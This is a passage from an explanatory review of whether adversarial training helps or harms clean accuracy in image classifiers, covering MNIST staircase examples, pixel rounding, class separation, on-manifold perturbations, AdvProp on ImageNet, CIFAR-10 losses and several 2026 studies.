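When m = 1 and there is no noise, the line f(x) = x passes through the target at every whole number, but its slope gives it a worst-case error of ε² at each one. Only a staircase function that is flat around each whole number reduces this error to zero.

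Suppose all the training inputs are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary training can fit them with the line, which correctly predicts 7 at x = 7. Adversarial training favours a staircase, which predicts 4 at x = 7 if its last step continues, a squared error of 9. The line is wrong at inputs slightly to one side of a whole number, but with ε = 0.25 the squared error there is only 0.0625, and such inputs are rare.

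This is why adversarial training had higher test error with small samples in their simulations, which concentrated most of the data on the first five steps. Adding random off-centre inputs to the training set, rather than the worst ones, had a similar effect. With enough data, every step appeared in the training set, and adversarial training did better than ordinary training because the model gave the right answer at off-centre inputs that were not in the training set.

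Adding unlabelled data, like adding labelled data, can reduce the loss from adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues trained an ordinary model, used it to label 1,000 extra inputs, and then trained adversarially on everything, which removed most of the loss. The ordinary model predicts well at the whole numbers after seeing only a few labels, so its predictions can replace the missing ones.

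At m = 0 the correct answer is zero everywhere, and the staircase becomes a flat line. Adversarial training now helps, because the attack punishes slopes that come from noise. Suppose there are four noisy measurements: 0.5 and −0.3 at x = 0, and 0.3 and −0.5 at x = 1. With ε = 0.25, the average squared errors of two candidate lines are:

| Line | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0.1 − 0.2x | 0.16 | 0.2025 |
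| f(x) = 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Ordinary training selects the sloped line, which predicts −0.7 at x = 4, while adversarial training selects the flat one, which is correct everywhere. The difference comes from the term 2ε|b||r|, which acts like an L1 penalty on the slope and grows stronger with the noise. Without noise, both methods find the flat line from a single measurement.

On MNIST, the benefit was largest with few training digits, as in the case with slope 0 and unlike the staircase. The comparison is loose, because few MNIST labels are wrong and so there is little label noise to average out. The errors that adversarial training prevents more likely come from accidental correlations between pixels and labels in a small sample. A robust MNIST classifier is also hard to call simple in the way a flat line is. The thresholds in the 2017 network were simple, but small networks that could learn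 to classify clean digits still failed when trained against PGD.

### MNIST in 2026

In August 2026, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* compared ordinary training, two versions of PGD training, and a new penalty that requires no attack, and found no clear gain or loss in clean accuracy. The penalty discourages large changes in the network's output along directions calculated from the network's activations.

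| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean mistakes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.48% | 52 | 88.40% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 99.46% | 54 | 96.64% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 99.43% | 57 | 96.15% |
| New penalty | 99.53% | 47 | 94.94% |

The attack in the last column is AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. AutoAttack and PGD training could each change an image by up to 7.5% of its own L2 norm, or about 0.7 for a typical digit. The PGD-trained networks were clearly more robust, but made only two and five more mistakes on clean images than the ordinary network. A gap of five could not be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided paired test, because even if all the disagreements between two networks went the same way, it would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The new penalty's lead of five is no more convincing, especially as that network was the best of 25 random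 initialisations on validation digits.

These results do not settle the argument about ε = 0.3, because an L∞ change of 0.3 to every pixel has an L2 norm of 8.4, about twelve times the limit used here. They agree with the 2018 results for small L2 perturbations, where training only on perturbed images led to 10 fewer mistakes at ε = 0.5 and 7 more at ε = 1.5.

The paper suggests that clean accuracy on MNIST may be saturated, with networks already too close to the best achievable score for a change to be visible. More seeds would not help much with gaps this small, because the choice of test digits alone could add a standard error of a little over two images. PGD training is also a slow way to lower clean error on MNIST. In this experiment, one epoch with 40 steps took about 110 seconds, roughly 20 times as long as an ordinary epoch.

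### Studies of the generalisation gap

Other papers use similar terms but address a different question. Rout (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Adversarial Regularization in Supervised Learning*, found that adversarial regularisation can improve generalisation on MNIST, but the adversary there is a second network, and the digits are not altered. This second network, called a discriminator, learns to tell the first network's outputs from the correct labels. The first network minimises its ordinary loss minus the discriminator's score, so it also learns to produce outputs that look like real labels. The technique comes from generative adversarial networks, which use a discriminator to train a network that makes realistic images.

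Rout also measured the difference between test loss and training loss, multiplied by a scaling factor, rather than clean test error. The experiments therefore don't show whether training on perturbed digits reduces the number of clean digits a network misclassifies.

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, studied changes to the inputs and derived a limit on how far the loss on new data can exceed the training loss. The limit depends on how quickly the loss can grow as an input moves away from a training example, and on the distance between the training set and the true data distribution. That distance is roughly how far the training examples would have to move, on average, to match the distribution. A network whose loss grows more slowly has a smaller limit, which is why results of this kind seem to favour adversarial training.

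However, Chu's bound limits only the gap, not the error itself, and it tightens very slowly with more data. For inputs with n dimensions, the distance Chu uses shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of training examples. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so going from one training image to 60,000 reduces that factor by only 1.4%. Chu acknowledges that this is much slower than in standard statistical bounds, and presents the result as a worst-case guarantee that avoids their dependence on network size.

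The distinction does not matter in practice in Raghunathan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, because every network classified all the clean training digits correctly. It would matter for an adversarially trained network that had not converged, because high training error could make the gap look small.

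## Which perturbations help or harm clean accuracy beyond MNIST

Training on adversarial examples usually reduces clean accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than it does on MNIST. Nøkland's gain on CIFAR-10 became a loss when the images were prepared differently, an early sign that the MNIST gains might not carry over. One reason may be that MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and so unusually well suited to thresholding.

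### Nearly binary digits

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an attack with ε = 0.3 can change the rounded value of only the pixels in that range, about 47 of the 784. When they added this rounding to an ordinary convolutional network, its error under a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method was at most 11.4%, close to the 10.7% that Mądry and colleagues reported for their PGD-trained network under a strong PGD attack. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, also concluded that the PGD-trained network did not do much better than simple rounding.

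The thresholds that Mądry and colleagues built in by hand gave no protection against PGD, perhaps because each filter output zero for dark pixels but passed on the brightness of lighter ones, so an attacker could still alter the strokes. Rounding protects both the dark pixels and the strokes.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that rounding has little effect on accuracy for ordinary digits. It also constructs pairs of images that a person would label differently but that become identical after rounding, so a network that rounds its inputs must misclassify at least one image in each pair. Rounding also gives only narrow protection against attacks. When Tramèr's group rotated the digits by 20 degrees before attacking them, accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and Mądry's. Without an attack, both networks misclassified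 fewer than 5% of the rotated digits.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that adding a thresholding layer to MNIST networks also let them reach good robust accuracy with far fewer training examples. Their theory predicts that thresholding helps mainly on nearly binary data.

All this helps explain why models can become robust on MNIST with so little loss of clean accuracy, but not why their clean error should fall. Rounding only removes information, so it could lower the error only by hiding accidental details, such as the exact grey at the edge of a stroke. Any such gain must be small, since rounding barely changes accuracy.

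### The distance between classes

Another possible explanation is that MNIST's classes lie unusually far apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L∞ distance between any two training images with different labels:

| Dataset | Typical ε | Smallest distance | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
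| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

An attacker can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the training images of every one of these datasets. MNIST's ratio of separation to ε is about the same as CIFAR-10's, and it drops to 2.5 at the larger ε of 0.3. If separation determined how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, MNIST at ε = 0.3 should lose more than CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, but in the experiments it loses less.

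Yang and colleagues proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and whose predictions don't change when an image is moved by up to r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. Moving it by up to r changes each distance by at most r, so its own class remains at least as near as any other. On MNIST, where r = 0.3685, an attack with ε = 0.3 would leave an image at most 0.3 from its own class and at least 0.437 from the others.

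This classifier requires the distance to every possible image of a class, but training provides only a sample of those images. The proof therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists if the classes are separated, but not that training will find it. L∞ separation is also a weak condition, because two CIFAR-10 images satisfy it if they differ by at least 0.212 in a single colour value.

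The result limits what follows from Tsipras and colleagues' proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict. In their example, the classes overlap. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) pointed out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that the attack also changes which class is actually more likely. With the numbers used earlier (900 weak features, η = 0.1 and p = 0.95), a typical attacked example of class +1 is over a million times more likely to belong to class −1, even when its strong feature still indicates +1, so a classifier is right to change its answer. An attack that leaves an MNIST digit readable to people does not change its most likely class.

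### Perturbations that produce plausible images

Stutz and colleagues studied where adversarial examples lie relative to the data. Most arrangements of 784 pixels look like noise, and realistic digits form a thin surface among them, called the data manifold. Slanting an 8 or thickening its strokes moves the image along this surface, while an ordinary attack moves it off the surface by adding a noise-like pattern.

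This is partly because a well-trained network has low loss on nearly all realistic images, so its loss hardly changes along the manifold. The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, therefore points almost straight off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found that the realistic image closest to an attacked one was nearly always the original.

They then made adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, or close to it:

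1. For each class, they trained a generative model called a VAE-GAN. An encoder compresses an image into ten numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into an image. A third network learns to distinguish the decoder's images from real ones, which pushes the decoder to make them realistic.
2. They encoded a training image and changed each of its ten numbers by up to 0.3, searching for the change that most increased the classifier's loss on the decoded image.
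3. They trained the classifier on the decoded image with the original label. The decoder had learned from only one class, so the image should still belong to that class.

They also created FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They trained small convolutional networks on 250 to 40,000 images and averaged five runs for each training-set size, but published the test errors only as curves.

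On-manifold training clearly lowered clean test error on FONTS, especially with few training images, and also helped on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters in MNIST's format. Most of the benefit disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, because the decoder's images were less realistic. Adversarially chosen shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, which need no decoder, restored the benefit there and worked better than random ones.

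Ordinary PGD examples with ε = 0.3 did worse, even though half of each training batch was clean. They may have reduced overfitting somewhat on EMNIST, but they raised test error on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST. On FONTS, ResNet-13, a deeper network, needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images when trained on these examples to match the accuracy of standard training. Stutz and colleagues suggested that the network has to learn to handle noise patterns that never occur in the test data, as well as the task itself.

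Perturbations that stay on the manifold can still harm accuracy if they make the label wrong. With one decoder for all classes, attacked images sometimes crossed into another class, and test error was slightly higher than with ordinary training, even though the limit on each number had been cut from 0.3 to 0.1.

Their experiments with ordinary attacks also support the earlier evidence on perturbation size. Stopping each attack as soon as the network's prediction changed gave better clean accuracy but somewhat lower robustness than running all 40 steps. DeepFool and Rozsa's small fast-gradient-sign steps also stop at about the point where the prediction changes, and neither raised clean error on MNIST.

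On-manifold training is like ordinary data augmentation, but it picks the most difficult variations. It also supplies information that the classifier would otherwise lack, particularly on FONTS, where it applies the same transformations that produced the test images. The gains are therefore good evidence that training on difficult but realistic images helps, but little evidence that pixel noise of the kind used on MNIST in 2014 does.

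### Separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images

On ImageNet, the mixed objective of 2014 can lower or raise clean accuracy, depending on how the network normalises its inputs. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, noted that batch normalisation assumes the images in a batch are broadly alike. If a unit's input averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, normalising both together subtracts 2, which centres neither kind.

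Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of batch-normalisation layers. Clean images pass through the main set and PGD examples through the auxiliary set, while all other weights are shared. Each training step generates PGD examples against the current network using the auxiliary layers, then updates the weights to reduce the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. At test time, the network uses only the main layers.

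Xie and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with the same mixture of images under shared normalisation. The changes below are in percentage points of clean accuracy, with ε set to 4 brightness levels out of 255. ResNets and EfficientNets are two families of convolutional networks, and higher numbers mean larger networks:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Mixture, shared normalisation | Mixture, separate normalisation |
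|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | about −1.1 | −0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | +0.6 | +0.7 |

Separate normalisation turned a large loss of clean accuracy into a gain on both ResNets, even though the convolutional weights were still trained on both clean and adversarial images. The same filters therefore seem to work for both kinds of image, and much of the harm from mixing them came from normalising them together. On EfficientNet-B7, however, the mixture helped almost as much without separate normalisation.

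A further test supports this explanation. When Xie and colleagues ran a trained EfficientNet-B0 on clean images through the auxiliary layers, its accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 73.7%. The drop was smaller for B7, from 85.2% to 83.3%, which suggests that larger networks represent the two kinds of image more similarly.

The gains are more convincing than most of those on MNIST. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the 0.7-point gain on B7 is about three standard errors, even without accounting for both models being tested on the same images. The 0.4-point gain on ResNet-50 is only 1.5 standard errors, but all the ResNets they tested improved. They reported no repeated runs. They also chose the best perturbation size for the EfficientNets on the same validation images they used to report accuracy, which slightly favours their method.

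The AdvProp experiments did not include random noise with its own normalisation layers, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on the adversarial direction. Ordinary training also received less computation, because each AdvProp update with five attack steps takes about seven passes through the network instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 epochs to save computation severely reduced accuracy, to 66.8%.

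AdvProp also improved B7's accuracy more than AutoAugment, a standard set of image distortions such as rotation and shearing. AutoAugment added 0.5 points over basic preprocessing, AdvProp added 0.9, and the two together added 1.2. On B0, adding AdvProp at ε = 4 to AutoAugment slightly lowered accuracy. The largest gains were on unusual images. B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult but unaltered photographs, rose from 37.7% to 44.7% with AdvProp, compared with 40.4% for the mixture with shared normalisation.

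Shared normalisation cannot explain the early disagreement on MNIST, because Goodfellow's maxout networks predate batch normalisation and Nøkland's networks did not use it. Shared normalisation may matter when researchers compare later results, because two experiments with the same loss can normalise their images differently.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes a few other methods that use adversarial examples to improve clean accuracy. One of them, for models that combine images and text, achieves strong results on tasks such as answering questions about a picture. The survey treats these methods as exceptions to the usual loss of clean accuracy.

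### The usual loss on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are a typical example of that loss. They trained a residual network and a wider version of it only on attacked images, with ε set to 8 brightness levels out of 255:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under fast gradient sign | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | Fast gradient sign | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
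| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | Fast gradient sign | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training made the wide network misclassify 790 more of the 10,000 clean test images, an increase of about 20 standard errors. Fast-gradient-sign training also reduced clean accuracy, in a way that resembles label leaking. Both networks trained this way were more accurate on fast-gradient-sign images than on clean ones, but they misclassified every image attacked with PGD.

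In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images, while the ordinary network classified 93.81% of the test images correctly. Underfitting therefore does not explain the loss of clean accuracy in these experiments. Adversarial training increased overfitting on clean images, which a regulariser should reduce.

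Adding dropout raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy to 85.20%, only a small part of what it had lost. On SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05%. The generalisation gap there shrank much more, from 5.11 points to −0.14, mainly because training accuracy fell by nearly four points.

### Attempts to reduce the loss in 2026

Researchers in 2026 still treat the loss of clean accuracy as an open problem. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined CIFAR-10 training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size can make it misclassify. Weakening the perturbations on these images barely affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary therefore seem to lower clean accuracy without adding much robustness.

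Their method weakens those perturbations and adds a second penalty. To compute the penalty, it makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. It then penalises any difference between the network's prediction for the blend and the same blend of its predictions for the two copies before the attack. Compared with standard PGD training on ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. The clean gain of 77 images is nearly four standard errors, counting only variation between runs. On a wider network, the clean gain was only five images.

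Wang and colleagues' main comparisons include no ordinarily trained network, but such networks from Mądry's and Yang's groups reached about 93% to 95% clean accuracy on the same dataset. The remaining loss in clean accuracy on ResNet-18 is therefore around ten points. Wang and colleagues also listed eleven earlier methods, with clean accuracies from 78.7% to 85.5%. The method with the highest clean accuracy had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 37.2%.

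*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that some training images help clean accuracy but harm robustness. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often the network misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 most often misclassified images from PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70% but raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%.

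They also trained networks only on the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | PGD training, clean accuracy | PGD training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Networks trained normally learned almost as much from hard images as from easy ones, but PGD-trained networks learned very little from the hard ones. Lee and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes networks memorise hard images instead of learning patterns that recur in new images. Under attack, the network correctly classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images when they were included in training, but none of them when they were left out.

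They proposed keeping hard images and making each label less certain the harder its image is. In an initial test, they softened the labels of the hard images by a fixed amount. Robust accuracy rose about as much as when they removed the images, and clean accuracy fell only marginally. This improves the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, but adversarial training still does not lower clean error.

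### Conditions that recur

On every dataset, explanations for why perturbations help or harm clean accuracy include perturbation size, how closely perturbed images match real ones, the amount of data and the network's capacity. These factors interact, so the best perturbation size for one network can reduce another's accuracy.

With AdvProp, the small EfficientNet-B0 was most accurate at ε = 1 (77.6%), and at ε = 4 it was less accurate than with ordinary training. B7 improved from 85.0% at ε = 1 to 85.2% at ε = 4 and 85.3% at ε = 6. With shared normalisation, raising ε from 4 to 6 lowered B7's accuracy from 85.1% to 85.0%. The earlier ImageNet experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, which found a loss of clean accuracy, used perturbations of up to 16 levels and a weaker network.

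Network capacity also affects clean accuracy on MNIST. Yang and colleagues tested TRADES, which adds a penalty to the clean loss when an attack changes the network's predictions. With the largest penalty they tried, a small network's clean accuracy fell from 99.20% to 97.54%, while a larger network's rose from 99.51% to 99.59%. The small network also misclassified 2.5% of its training digits, a clear sign of underfitting. The larger network's gain amounts to eight test images and could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, Mądry's wide network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and the simple one lost 13.3. Limited capacity cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, since Yang's network fitted its clean training images almost perfectly.

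More training data shrinks the advantage of adversarial training on MNIST, but on FONTS, as in Raghunathan's staircase example, it makes up for the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. The difference may depend on whether the attack mainly makes the network rely less on accidental patterns or mainly makes the task harder to learn.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed how perturbation size and the amount of data interact. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight each patch gets. In their simplified model, one patch carries a signal that identifies the class and the others contain random noise. They distinguished three ranges of perturbation size:

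- With small perturbations, training proceeds much as it does on clean images.
- With moderate ones, attention stays almost equal across patches and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It trains more slowly and needs more data or a stronger signal.
- Once perturbations are as large as the signal, the attacker can hide the class, and every classifier has at least 25% error under attack.

For small and moderate perturbations, they proved that clean test error can be very low even when the network fits its training data almost perfectly. The required number of images grows with the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio. Experiments on artificial data and on MNIST digits with added noise followed this pattern. The theory gives an upper limit on clean error but does not compare it with the error after ordinary training, so it identifies when adversarial training does little harm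 but not when it improves clean accuracy.
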